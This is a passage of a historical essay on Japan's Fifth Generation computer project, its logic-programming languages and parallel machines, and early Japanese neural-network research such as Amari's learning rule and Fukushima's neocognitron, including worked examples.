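Humanoid research did, however, train people who later worked on machine learning. The runner-up in the 2012 contest was the University of Tokyo's Intelligent Systems and Informatics (ISI) Laboratory, which studies how intelligence depends on having a body. The ISI Laboratory lists a "baby robot" and a humanoid that tumbles among its projects. Its director, Yasuo Kuniyoshi, had earlier led a government-funded humanoid project in which Tatsuya Harada took part, according to the grant record in KAKEN's *Semantic Humanoid Interaction*. Both men were on the 2012 team.

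### How much skill carried over

Building robot arms contributed almost nothing directly to deep learning. Machine vision contributed more, since it gave Japanese engineers decades of experience with cameras and image processing. But much of that experience was in designing features by hand and building special-purpose circuits. The circuits became less important as ordinary processors improved, and deep networks later learned their own features.

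The benefits of factory vision also spread beyond Japan. Hitachi's method of assembling transistors was soon used for more complex chips, and the company passed it on to other semiconductor and equipment makers around the world. Better chip production helped everyone who used computers, including Japan's competitors in AI.

The clearest transfer was through university researchers such as Kuniyoshi and Harada, who moved between robotics and image recognition. But image recognition in Japan also had roots outside robotics. In *Television and the Origins of Visual Pattern Recognition AI in Japan*, Hsiung (2024) traces today's data-driven computer vision to 1960s research at the national broadcaster, NHK, where interest in neural networks was unrelated to selling factory robots.

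The Tokyo result makes it hard to argue that robotics left Japanese researchers in a uniquely bad position. The Tokyo team used a method close to those of the leading European teams and beat them. It also came first in the contest's separate test of fine-grained recognition, which included telling dog breeds apart, although Toronto did not enter that test. Most teams in the main contest switched to deep networks within a year. The lack of overlap between robots and machine learning can explain why Japan had no head start in 2012. But a laboratory in second place had a good chance to catch up, so Japan's weak position in the following years needs a further explanation.

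## Project records: the Fifth Generation and its successor

A common explanation for Japan's weak position after 2012 is that the government had already committed its money and prestige to the wrong kind of AI. The Fifth Generation project left records detailed enough to check how much it cost, what it produced and how likely it is to have crowded out machine learning.

### The plan

In the mid-1970s MITI asked the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body backed by government and industry, to look into a computer that would break with existing designs. The main study ran from 1979 to 1981. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces, for readers abroad, a summary of the whole project by Koichi Furukawa, who took part in the study and later led some of ICOT's research. Furukawa counted well over a hundred study meetings. The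 members came from universities, government laboratories, the telephone company and the big computer makers, and included a banker and a shipbuilder.

JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) called for computers that could learn, take in speech, pictures and documents, converse in everyday language, and write programs from a description of what the user wanted. The hope was that such machines would help Japan cope with an ageing population, scarce energy and low productivity in farming, fishing and services.

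The study produced a much narrower plan. The committee had considered several kinds of computer, including supercomputers and machines for large databases, and put inference at the centre. It proposed a prototype with about 1,000 processors that would make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second. Logic programming would link the hardware to the software. The plan allotted three years to basic technologies, then four to parts of the system and three to the full prototype. MITI later added an eleventh year for evaluation and improvements.

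MITI paid for the entire Fifth Generation project. The initial stage cost about 8 billion yen, the intermediate stage 22 billion, the years from 1989 to 1991 about 21 billion, and the extra year 3.6 billion. The total was about 54 billion yen. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts this to $417 million, or about $38 million a year. DARPA planned to spend about three times as much a year on Strategic Computing.

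ICOT had between 40 and 100 researchers, according to *言語をつくる* ("Making languages", 2018), a talk by Kazunori Ueda, who designed the project's central programming language. Most of the staff were on loan from computer companies. Two Swedish reviewers, Haridi and Sundstrom, write in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* that assignments usually lasted about four years, although many of the key people stayed longer.

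### A small logic program

The program below illustrates logical inference with a family tree. It has three facts and one rule and is written in Prolog, the best-known logic programming language.

```
parent(hana, ichiro).
parent(ichiro, kenji).
parent(ichiro, yumi).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first line means that Hana is a parent of Ichiro. The last line means that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some person Y and Y is a parent of Z. Capital letters stand for unknowns. To find Hana's grandchildren, the user enters `grandparent(hana, W)`, and Prolog looks for values of W that make the statement true:

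1. The question matches the rule, with Hana as X. There are now two statements to prove, `parent(hana, Y)` and `parent(Y, W)`.
2. `parent(hana, Y)` matches the first fact, so Y is Ichiro.
3. The remaining statement has become `parent(ichiro, W)`. It matches the second fact, so W is Kenji.

If each successful match counts as one inference, the first answer takes three. Prolog can then undo the last match and try the next fact, which gives Yumi as a second answer after one more inference. A complete search also includes three attempted matches that fail, such as comparing `parent(ichiro, W)` with the fact about Hana. At 150 million inferences a second, a machine could find 50 million such first answers a second if all its processors had work to do.

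The program does not change as it runs. Somebody has to add a fact if Yumi has a child, and a rule if the user wants to know about great-grandparents. But the user can trace every answer to the facts and the rule behind it.

ICOT's researchers wanted to run AI programs on highly parallel machines, but very little was known about how to connect the two. Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, describes logic programming as the project's central working hypothesis for connecting them. ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, also thought logic programming suited human language extremely well, and in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (1987) he presented advanced translation software as a typical use for the new computers.

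### From Prolog to GHC and KL1

Prolog's method of going back and trying again works well on one processor but is awkward when hundreds share a problem, because one processor may already be using a value that another is about to withdraw. Furukawa wrote that Prolog's lack of concurrency, the ability of several parts of a program to run at the same time and exchange information, was a serious problem for the project.

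In April 1983 a group under Furukawa started to design a replacement. The new language had to be good enough for writing parallel programs of every kind, including an entire operating system. That October the group invited Keith Clark, Steve Gregory and Ehud Shapiro, who had designed early concurrent logic languages. Shapiro commented on the draft requirements, "Too many good features." The group then looked instead for the smallest set of features that would make logic programming work concurrently.

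Ueda responded in December 1984 with Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC), and wrote the first working version in a day and a half. ICOT's hardware engineers liked it too, and early in 1985 it became the basis of Kernel Language 1 (KL1), in which ICOT later wrote most of its software. Ueda concluded that people agreed on GHC because it was simple.

In GHC, each rule can begin with a condition called a guard. The program commits to the first rule whose guard succeeds and permanently discards the alternatives. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a history of Prolog, calls this approach committed choice. Because the program never withdraws a value, other processors can use it as soon as it appears. Two processes can therefore communicate through an unknown they share. For example, one process can wait until X has the value "ok" and continue once the other supplies it.

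The disadvantage of committed choice was the loss of automatic search, which had been one of Prolog's main attractions for AI. In the family tree example, the program would return either Kenji or Yumi and discard the other, unless the programmer wrote extra code to collect both. Haridi and Sundstrom found that ICOT's efforts to reproduce Prolog's methods in KL1 had only partly succeeded. Much of ICOT's early research on human language relied on Prolog, and ICOT could not make good use of that research after the change.

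Carl Hewitt, an American computer scientist who had proposed a rival model of concurrent computing, thought the problem was more fundamental. In *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), he argued that ICOT's languages had difficulty with shared resources such as a bank balance, which many programs may read at once but only one may change at a time. This was difficult but possible, since ICOT wrote a multi-user operating system in KL1, and any such system has to control access to shared resources.

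### What the machines achieved

ICOT first built single-processor workstations, the PSI machines, then connected 64 of them, and finally designed five models of parallel inference machine (PIM). A government committee assessed them in the project's final evaluation report, *第五世代コンピュータ・プロジェクト 最終評価報告書* (1993).

| Machine | Date | Processors | Inferences per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-I | 1983 | 1 | 35,000 | Ueda |
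| PSI-II | 1986 | 1 | 330,000 | Ueda |
| Multi-PSI | 1988 | 64 | 5 million | Ueda |
| PIM/m | 1992 | 256 | 153 million | Final evaluation |
| PIM/p | by 1993 | 512 | 156 million | Final evaluation |

The speed target set in 1981 was a range of 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second. The committee considered it comfortably met at more than 150 million, comparing that result with the bottom of the range. ICOT passed 1,000 processors only by adding up all five models, since no single machine had that many.

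The speeds are uncertain. The committee gives PIM/p's 156 million inferences a second as a peak, and Ueda later put PIM/m at 200 million. A forecast in Furukawa's summary implies only about 200,000 for each PIM processor, which would be roughly 50 million for PIM/m, well short of the target. Furukawa may have been describing ordinary programs rather than the best case.

Results on real programs are more informative. ICOT's theorem prover, which searches for mathematical proofs, ran more than 200 times faster on 256 processors than on one. A program for simulating electronic circuits ran 166 times faster on 256 processors, even though the problem was hard to divide among them. These speedups were impressive for 1992, when most parallel computers were designed for regular numerical calculations. The theorem prover also settled part of an open problem in algebra.

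Connecting many processors clearly helped, but the case for designing special ones was much weaker. The committee reports that the theorem prover was 400 to 1,000 times as fast as well-regarded programs on workstations. Parallelism accounts for a 200-fold gain, which leaves a factor of two to five for each processor, and some of that came from better algorithms.

ICOT and its partners built about twenty experimental applications, mainly to test the technology. These included a Go player, a program that compared protein sequences, and a legal program that combined the text of the law with past judgments to suggest how a court might treat a new case. The legal program's first reasoning module took about 4,500 lines of code and nine months of one person's work. The committee was pleased with the applications but acknowledged that many problems remained before anyone could build full practical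 systems.

### The evaluations

Several of the people who evaluated the project were closely connected with it. In 1992 foreign researchers wrote personal assessments, each using their own criteria. The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel was the most enthusiastic. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) called the project "an outstanding success" because it had used logic for both machines and software and had shown large gains from parallelism. He also wrote that he had shared Fuchi's vision since 1979. He was well qualified to judge the technical work but unlikely to question whether logic had been the right choice.

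Evan Tick, an American who had worked at ICOT for a year, noted in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that most foreign researchers praised the project's vision and saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as its main failure. He thought they had missed its training of a generation of computer scientists. He wrote that engineers from rival companies worked together, used email and published their results. An unusually high proportion earned doctorates, and several changed employers or became professors, which was rare at a time of lifetime employment. Tick called these opinions unsubstantiated and gave no numbers, but they make it harder to argue that the project simply used up Japan's talent.

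Haridi and Sundstrom thought the technical results exceeded expectations for a project with a fixed deadline and temporary staff. They objected mainly to the deadline. ICOT spent most of its last four years building the machines it had already designed, so it had little chance to respond to new research. They would have preferred funding for each stage to depend on the results of the previous one.

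The official Japanese studies also reached favourable conclusions. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, considered the project's effect on academic research, its benefits to other countries and whether it had supported work that companies would not have funded. They concluded that the project had achieved its aim of doing basic research for the international community, and argued that it should not be judged by commercial results because strengthening Japanese industry had never been the goal.

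That last claim is too strong. In its 1981 report, JIPDEC listed meeting international competition among the purposes of the new computers and expected the project to help Japan's computer industry and give the country bargaining power. Furukawa's account is more believable. He describes a debate about moving national projects away from catching up with foreign industry and towards riskier scientific work. Competitiveness was one aim among several, and probably a long-term one. It also matters that Nakamura and Shibuya first published their study in 1995 through MITI's own research institute.

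The same two researchers were less positive when they wrote with the economist Hiroyuki Odagiri. In *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997) examined whether the usual economic arguments for cooperative research applied to ICOT. They found that combining different companies' skills, one of those arguments, may have mattered less than in the earlier chip consortium. They gave ICOT more credit for spreading knowledge and for bringing researchers together in a country where few people changed jobs, but they doubted that it could serve as a model for later projects.

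In *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation*, the historian Colin Garvey (2019) tries to explain why the project has such a poor reputation despite so many favourable reviews. Garvey describes it as an open, international programme with no plan to sell products. American experts nevertheless presented it as a threat to US dominance in computing. In Garvey's account, people later judged the project by forecasts that its critics and competitors had made. This argument is convincing about commercial sales, but it does not answer the technical objections, because ICOT chose its own hardware and research agenda.

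Ueda doubts that anyone can give a final verdict on the project, because a large project's academic, economic and human results do not add up to one score, and nobody can compare it with the project that might have taken its place. He thinks that even 25 years is too soon to judge its ideas. Some of them have lasted. Ueda traces parts of IBM's X10 language to concurrent logic programming, and an American developer of Swift, a language for parallel computing, told him that it was the same idea in another form. *GLP* (2026), a proposal for a new logic language for AI, still cites GHC. These are signs of influence on programming languages, which falls far short of the leadership in AI that people had expected.

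### Special hardware and its software

When the project began, many AI researchers thought they needed special computers. Haridi and Sundstrom praised ICOT for responding to this trend with its first workstation. But they saw a clear shift to general-purpose hardware from about 1985, three years into the plan, and ICOT did not follow it.

General-purpose chips were improving every year, and their makers could spread the cost of each design over a large market. Tick thought critics could fairly accuse ICOT of naively trying to surpass the fast microprocessors of the time. The PIM machines gave Japanese manufacturers some experience of designing processors, but he suspected they could have gained it by designing a more conventional chip.

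The special machines also kept the software from spreading. By Ueda's count, ICOT produced about 100 of its first workstations, 300 of the second model and six of the 64-processor systems. Only people with access to one of these machines could run the large KL1 programs. ICOT released a version of the language for ordinary Unix computers, but Furukawa considered it suitable only for learning. Haridi and Sundstrom thought that if the software had not depended on special machines, foreign researchers would have tested it and sent back useful criticism years earlier.

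MITI tried to repair this with a two-year follow-on project, which cost 2.8 billion yen and produced KLIC, software that ran KL1 on ordinary computers. Ueda revived KLIC in 2016 and found that one modern processor core ran its programs ten times faster than ten cores had twenty years earlier. Each core had therefore become roughly a hundred times as fast without being specially designed for logic programming. The National Science Museum in Tokyo now keeps PIM/m and PIM/p, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum.

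Even without this problem, the PIM machines would have been of little use for deep learning. ICOT designed them for irregular work, in which each processor follows a different chain of reasoning. Training a neural network consists mostly of regular arithmetic on large tables of numbers. The committee thought other projects were already doing that kind of parallel computing.

### Speech, images and learning

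For the history of AI, the most important criticism of the Fifth Generation project is that it lacked learning from data. The omission is more puzzling because the original 1981 plan listed learning, speech and images as goals, all areas where neural networks later did very well.

Halfway through the project, ICOT dropped speech and images and concentrated on written language. According to the final evaluation, the researchers had wanted to treat speech and images as knowledge rather than numerical data, but realised that this would require an enormous store of organised background knowledge. They therefore turned to the basic methods for building one.

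The Toronto network of 2012 learned its features from raw pixels, an approach ICOT had decided against. ICOT's researchers had correctly seen how much knowledge a computer needs to interpret a picture. They expected people to write that knowledge down, and in the 1980s they had some reason to, since no collections of a million labelled images existed for a computer to learn from.

ICOT did some research on learning. Furukawa lists induction, or drawing general rules from particular cases, among its research topics, and the committee mentions theoretical work on learning. But this work stayed within logic and did not lead to systems trained on large amounts of data. In March 1993 the committee still placed pattern recognition and learning among the subjects outside the project.

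### Real World Computing

MITI's next large computing programme, Real World Computing, was meant to handle the incomplete and imprecise information of everyday life. Its researchers worked on neural and statistical methods as well as on parallel computers. Hwang (1992), in *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過*, a Korean assessment of the Fifth Generation, reports that the founding committee of Real World Computing's research association met on 19 and 20 May 1992 to discuss the next ten years. ICOT's final conference opened on 1 June, so the ministry was already planning to support neural networks before the Fifth Generation had ended.

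The new programme was less of a break in other ways. Philip Treleaven, a British computer scientist who reviewed the Fifth Generation, had read the new programme's early plans and wrote in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that they were strikingly similar to those of the Fifth Generation. Some of that similarity is natural, since the planners of 1981 had also wanted machines that could see, hear and learn.

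*Effectiveness of Japan's government sponsored research project* (Nakamura, 2002) compares the two programmes by how often other researchers cited their papers in the first six years. Real World Computing did well on this measure. The paper also reports signs that participating companies increased their patenting, which it attributes to knowledge spreading from the programme to their other research.

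The citation result is weak evidence that Real World Computing was the better programme. The two programmes started ten years apart and worked in different fields, and papers in a larger or faster-growing field usually collect more citations. Six years is also too short to capture ideas that become important later. The patent result is uncertain because companies that join a research programme may already be expanding their research. Statistical studies of many consortia try to correct for this by comparing members with similar non-members. Nakamura, too, worked at the ministry's research institute, and he thought the programme could have achieved much more if its members had cooperated better.

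Real World Computing is evidence against the view that Japan fell behind because its government would not pay for neural networks. The government began funding them twenty years before the 2012 ImageNet contest, but this did not give Japan a lead in machine learning. The funding may have come too early, since large image collections and cheap graphics processors did not yet exist. Researchers elsewhere also lacked them in the 1990s.

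### The foreign response

The Fifth Generation had its largest immediate effect outside Japan. Government delegations left the 1981 conference in Tokyo worried. According to Treleaven, they concluded that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research and that the project might make it the world leader in computers. Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, describes the following decade as a global arms race in AI.

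The main programmes were these:

- DARPA's Strategic Computing was the American answer to Japan, according to Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*.
- The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was a research consortium of American companies, based in Texas.
- Alvey was a British programme that brought together companies, universities and government. Ray (1993), writing for Japan's science policy institute, used it as his case study of a European response.
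- ESPRIT was the European Community's programme for joint research in information technology, and it began in 1984.

Treleaven thought it impossible to exaggerate the project's effect on how Europe organised research. Before 1981, he recalled, companies and universities had little contact even within one country, and companies in different European countries had almost none. Joint research on technology not yet ready for sale then became the normal way to spend public money. His own university, University College London, came to work more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. Treleaven belonged to the community he was describing, and Europe might have moved this way anyway as its markets integrated, but the timing makes it likely that the Japanese project at least sped up the change.

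It is harder to know how much of the alarm was sincere because, as McCarthy pointed out in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, Western researchers were also using Japan to press their own governments.

Britain and the other European countries copied Japan's way of organising research in their rival programmes, and they did not come to lead in deep learning either. Haridi and Sundstrom credit ICOT with influencing the creation of their employer, the Swedish Institute of Computer Science. Tick urged Japan to set up a permanent institute of this kind, which could have recruited directly from universities and kept its researchers without having to deliver a product by a fixed date.

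### Did it crowd out machine learning or discredit AI?

Nothing in the project's records shows that it drew researchers or money away from neural networks, and its staff numbers make a large effect unlikely. ICOT had at most 100 places and assignments lasted about four years, so roughly 275 people could have passed through it in eleven years, or fewer if many stayed on. Most came from computer companies and would otherwise probably have worked on ordinary hardware and software. Companies also did part of the research in their own laboratories, so the total number of people involved was higher, but it is not in the records.

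The project may also have crowded out other research less directly, because its prestige could influence what students chose to study and what professors thought was worth funding, even if it employed few of them. Showing this would require evidence that researchers changed fields or that neural-network proposals failed because of the project. Neural-network research in Japan continued outside the project, and the publications from those years are a better place to look than ICOT's accounts.

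The idea that the project gave AI a bad name has more support, but the evidence mostly concerns reputation. In his 2018 talk, Ueda showed an email from the conference's programme chair, a computer scientist born in 1981. The chair had always assumed that the Fifth Generation was a great failure, and changed his mind only after hearing Ueda speak two years earlier. One email cannot show how common this view was, but even a specialist in programming languages had picked it up without knowing the work.

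Retellings have added errors. The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* says thousands of researchers joined from Japan's leading semiconductor companies, but ICOT never had more than about a hundred. It also says the American government responded by founding a research institute in Texas, apparently MCC, which private companies founded. Exaggerating the project's size makes its failure more dramatic and makes crowding out seem more plausible than it was.

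The project does not seem to have discredited AI with the Japanese government, since MITI started Real World Computing at once and paid for two more years of work on KL1. Companies had their own reasons for disappointment. JIPDEC observed that many had tried expert systems, but that AI was unlikely to spread further until there were established methods for building them. According to the final evaluation, companies had also invested heavily in machine translation, then found that their systems worked only for restricted subjects. American companies and researchers lost confidence too. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) describes how promises about AI in the United States had led to a "winter" of pessimism and low funding even before the boom of the 1980s. American AI recovered from such periods, so a loss of confidence cannot by itself explain Japan's position after 2012.

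## The research record: neural networks in Japan before 2012

Between 1967 and 1989, researchers in Japan published several of the ideas behind deep learning, in some cases years before the better-known North American versions. A lack of ideas therefore cannot explain why Japan did not lead after 2012. It is harder to explain why groups elsewhere achieved more with the same ideas.

### Amari and the middle layer

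In 1957 the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron, a neural network with an input layer, a middle layer and an output layer. It learned only by adjusting the weights between the middle layer and the output layer.

Shun-ichi Amari, a mathematical engineer, finished his doctorate in 1963, moved to Kyushu University and set up a study circle on the perceptron with other young researchers. In an interview for Science Portal's *Japan's Top Researcher in Neural Networks*, he recalled how they got the middle layer to learn. The perceptron's units were either on or off. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves such a unit's output unchanged, so the program has no way to determine whether to raise or lower the weight. Amari's circle used units with a continuous output, such as 0.12 or 3.61. A small change to any weight then slightly changes the final answer, and calculus can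 be used to find which direction reduces the error.

Amari's method was stochastic gradient descent, which corrects the weights after each randomly chosen example instead of first averaging the error over all of them. With the earlier formula y = wx, the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and a step size of 0.1, the first example moves w from 0 to 0.4 and the second moves it to 1.68. A misleading example can push the weights the wrong way, but each step takes so little computation that the method suits very large datasets. Programmers still train large networks with variants of it.

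Amari's *A Theory of Adaptive Pattern Classifiers* (1967) is mainly about linear classifiers, which separate two categories with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Amari proved that, under certain conditions, his procedure finds the best line even when no line separates the categories perfectly. In *Backpropagation and stochastic gradient descent method* (1993), he pointed out that he had also proposed the procedure for networks with many layers.

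### Backpropagation

Training a network with several layers requires calculating how the error changes with every weight, including those far from the output. Backpropagation does this for all the weights in one backward pass.

Suppose a first weight of 2 multiplies the input and a second weight of 3 multiplies the result. An input of 1 gives an output of 6. If the right answer is 4, the output is 2 too high and the squared error is 4. The slopes are:

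- Second weight: 2 × the miss × the value it received = 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.
- First weight: 2 × the miss × the second weight × the input = 2 × 2 × 3 × 1 = 12.

The first weight affects the output only through the second, so the first weight's slope includes the second weight. With a step size of 0.01, the weights move to 1.88 and 2.92, the output falls to about 5.5 and the squared error falls to about 2.2. In a deep network, the program works back through the layers in the same way. Real networks also put a curved function between the layers, because without it several layers could do no more than a single layer.

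David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation famous in 1986. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) says they reinvented a scheme that others had already applied to related problems. It gives them more credit for showing that a network with a hidden layer, which sits between input and output, could learn tasks that are impossible without one.

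Amari considers the 1986 idea exactly the same as his own, and he is right about the principle of changing every layer's weights to follow the slope. But the backward pass is a separate step, for which the Academy cites Seppo Linnainmaa, who described it in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970, and Paul Werbos. Amari says that much faster computers made the large simulations of the 1980s possible, and that by then people had completely forgotten his theory.

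### Associative memory

In 1969 an influential American book pointed out the limits of the perceptron, and funding for neural networks largely disappeared, but Japanese research continued. RIKEN's *2024年ノーベル物理学賞に関する特別講演 録画公開* (2025), which introduces a recorded lecture by Amari, attributes this to contact between brain physiologists and mathematicians and calls Japan an advanced country in the field in the 1960s and 1970s. This is a participant's view, but the papers of 1972 support it.

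That year Amari and Kaoru Nakano each published an associative memory, a network that recalls a whole pattern from a damaged version. For example, four units can store the pattern +1, +1, −1, −1. The connection between two units is +1 if they have the same value in the pattern and −1 if they differ. If the first unit is changed to −1, the network updates it by multiplying each other unit's value by that unit's connection to the first, then adding the results. The second unit contributes +1 × +1, and the third and fourth each contribute −1 × −1. The total is +3, which is positive, so the first unit returns to +1.

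Masato Okada, a University of Tokyo researcher who worked on the theory of these networks, writes in *2024 Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry* (2025) that Amari's model is equivalent to the one the American physicist John Hopfield published in 1982. Hopfield also defined an energy for the network, which falls as the network settles on a memory, and so connected it with the physics of magnets. Okada credits this connection with bringing many physicists into brain research, but the Japanese papers had no comparable effect.

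### The neocognitron, layer by layer

Kunihiko Fukushima worked at the research laboratories of the broadcaster NHK. His earlier network, the cognitron, treated a letter as a new pattern if it moved. *Neocognitron* (1980) solved this problem with two kinds of cell, modelled on cells that the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had described in the visual system.

Each S-cell receives signals from a patch of five by five points and detects one feature, such as the pointed top of a letter A. The S-cells form planes, and all the cells in a plane detect the same feature in different places, so if the A moves, another cell in the same plane responds.

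Each C-cell receives signals from a group of neighbouring S-cells in one plane and responds strongly if any of them does, so a small shift in the feature's position has little effect on the C-cell's response.

The network then repeats this pair of S-cell and C-cell layers. S-cells in the second stage combine signals from all the first-stage planes and respond to arrangements of features, such as the pointed top of an A above the two places where its crossbar meets the sides. Because the first C-cells tolerate small shifts in the position of each feature, the second-stage S-cells still respond to a distorted A. After a third pair of layers, a single cell responds to an A anywhere in the image.

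| Layer | Cells | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 16 × 16 | Receive the image |
| First S-layer | 24 planes of 16 × 16 | Detect simple features |
| First C-layer | 24 planes of 10 × 10 | Tolerate small shifts |
| Second S-layer | 24 planes of 8 × 8 | Detect arrangements of features |
| Second C-layer | 24 planes of 6 × 6 | Tolerate larger shifts |
| Third S-layer | 24 planes of 2 × 2 | Detect whole patterns |
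| Third C-layer | 24 single cells | Respond to a pattern in any position |

Sharing weights within a plane greatly reduced the number of weights the neocognitron had to learn. The first S-layer had 6,144 cells with 25 connections each, or 153,600 connections. But each of its 24 planes needed only one set of 25 weights, for a total of 600. The whole network had about 29,500 adjustable weights, roughly one two-thousandth of the number in the Toronto network of 2012.

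### Training without a teacher

Fukushima trained the neocognitron on unlabeled patterns. For each pattern, the program selected the S-cells that responded most strongly in their area, at most one per plane, and strengthened the connections that had been active. It then made the same change to every other cell in the plane. Because the planes competed, they came to detect different features.

After being trained on the digits 0 to 4, twenty times each, Fukushima's neocognitron had a separate output cell for each digit. It also recognised versions that he had shifted, distorted or partly erased. With all ten digits, it worked only if he tuned the settings and presented the patterns skilfully. Fukushima thought 24 planes per layer were too few, but his computer lacked the memory for more. He gave examples of correct recognition but no error rate on a large test, so the network's accuracy is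 hard to compare with that of later networks.

Yann LeCun, then at Bell Laboratories in the United States, trained networks of similar design by backpropagation in 1989. Okada counts him among the first to do so. LeCun's program compared the network's answer for each training image with the correct one and adjusted all the layers to reduce the difference.

The neocognitron strengthened features that produced a strong response, whether or not they helped to tell characters apart. A network trained on its errors learns features that distinguish characters, even small ones such as the short stroke that turns an O into a Q. Each additional labelled image can also reveal another error to correct. This advantage was modest in 1989 but became very large once researchers had a million labelled images. According to the Academy, several American banks used LeCun's approach to read handwritten digits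 on cheques from the mid-1990s.

### Speech at ATR and letters in Osaka

In 1988 Wei Zhang and colleagues at Osaka University presented a simplified neocognitron with shared weights, which they had trained by backpropagation to recognise letters. The network was shift-invariant, meaning it detected the same features wherever they appeared.

ATR, a research institute in Osaka, was working on automatic translation of telephone calls. Its internal report *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks*, by Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues, is dated 30 October 1987. The journal version, which the same group published under the same title in 1989, describes a network that shared its weights across time, much as the neocognitron shared them across the image. This let it recognise a sound that came slightly early or late.

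The task was to tell apart the consonants B, D and G in Japanese words. Three professional announcers each recorded 5,240 common words, and the researchers used half for training and half for testing. They compared the neural network with hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of how sounds follow one another and were the leading method in speech recognition at the time. On 1,946 test sounds, the neural network was right 98.5 percent of the time (about 30 errors) and the best hidden Markov model 93.7 percent (about 120 errors).

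Waibel and colleagues interpreted this result cautiously. They had tried several hidden Markov models, but not every kind. The two methods also received the sound in different forms, so the network itself may not account for the whole difference. Each speaker had a separate network, and the test covered only three consonants. Training a network took days on a four-processor supercomputer, while training a hidden Markov model took about an hour on a smaller machine. ATR did try to extend the result. *Parallelism, Hierarchy, Scaling in Time-Delay Neural Networks for Spotting Phonemes and CV-Syllables* (Sawai, Waibel and colleagues, 1989) reported a larger network for all the sounds of Japanese.

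The first ATR network was an international project. Alexander Waibel was visiting from Carnegie Mellon University, Kevin Lang was a doctoral student there, and Hinton was in Toronto. Toshiyuki Hanazawa had come from Mitsubishi Electric and Kiyohiro Shikano from the telephone company NTT. A Japanese laboratory with engineers from large companies was working with one of the inventors of modern backpropagation within about a year of the 1986 paper. This was in the middle of the Fifth Generation project, which shows that the government's interest in logic left room for good work on neural networks, although a few prominent papers cannot show how many other researchers changed fields.

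### Who kept going

The 1980s enthusiasm for neural networks faded almost everywhere. Okada recalls that machine learning researchers turned to other statistical methods, such as support vector machines. At a banquet during the field's main conference, someone drew laughter by remarking that mentioning backpropagation in a paper was highly correlated with rejection.

Fukushima had left NHK by then. In *Japanese scientists were pioneers of AI, yet they're being written out* (2024), the historian Hansun Hsiung, who has led a project to interview people from the laboratory, writes that Fukushima saw his networks mainly as a way to understand the brain. He had little interest in training the neocognitron on larger data sets, while NHK wanted practical technology, and he resigned in 1988. Hsiung may overstate the contrast slightly. In 1980 Fukushima also promised engineers a drastic improvement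 in pattern recognition, and his computer prevented him from trying a larger network.

The Japanese government continued to fund related research. Besides the Real World Computing programme, the education ministry funded a project on the statistical physics of information processing from 2002 to 2005 and a successor from 2006 to 2009. Amari directed RIKEN's Brain Science Institute from 2003 to 2008. Much of the statistical physics concerned what networks could do in principle, and the work did not aim to build the largest network a computer could train. The same mathematics proved useful for error-correcting codes and mobile phone signals. Okada, who led a later project in this series, regards the work as a foundation of data-driven science in Japan.

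The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) supported people who were trying to make deep networks work. Hinton was already a fellow in 1987, and in 2004 CIFAR began a programme under his leadership that included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German AI researcher, complains in his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* (2015) that these three CIFAR-funded collaborators cite each other heavily, but belonging to such a close group probably helped them continue while deep networks were out of fashion.

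In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues showed that they could train a deep network by pretraining it one layer at a time. Okada recalls that at a symposium in 2007, a well-known Japanese machine learning researcher dismissed the idea as a tall tale. One remark is weak evidence about a whole country, especially since many researchers elsewhere had the same doubts.

Okada believes that deep learning took off mainly because of faster computers and the huge number of training examples on the internet, not because of any fundamental change in theory. This explains the timing convincingly, but it explains less well why Toronto rather than Tokyo won the 2012 ImageNet contest. ImageNet was an American collection, but the Tokyo team had its images too, and the graphics cards that Toronto used were on sale in Japan. Toronto's advantage was having people with years of practice at training deep networks.

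### How quickly Japanese groups responded

Japanese institutions took about three years to react on a large scale. *Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an essay on Nippon.com by the founder of an AI teaching programme at the University of Tokyo, placed Japan in a second group far behind the leaders. In May 2015 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry opened an AI research centre and recruited its head from Microsoft's laboratory in China. Companies, including the start-up Preferred Networks, were also starting to invest.

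Some academics remained sceptical of deep learning. *Deep Learning's Rise Leaves Japan Playing AI Catchup* (Nippon.com, 2017) describes the planning of two sessions for the Japanese AI society's meeting in June 2016. One academic joked that nobody would come if the titles included the words "deep learning". The essay also says that hardly any Japanese university had a dedicated researcher in the field. This is probably too harsh, and the essay is unreliable on history, since it says Japanese researchers first considered thinking machines in the mid-1980s. The story about the meeting is better evidence because the writer was helping to plan the sessions.

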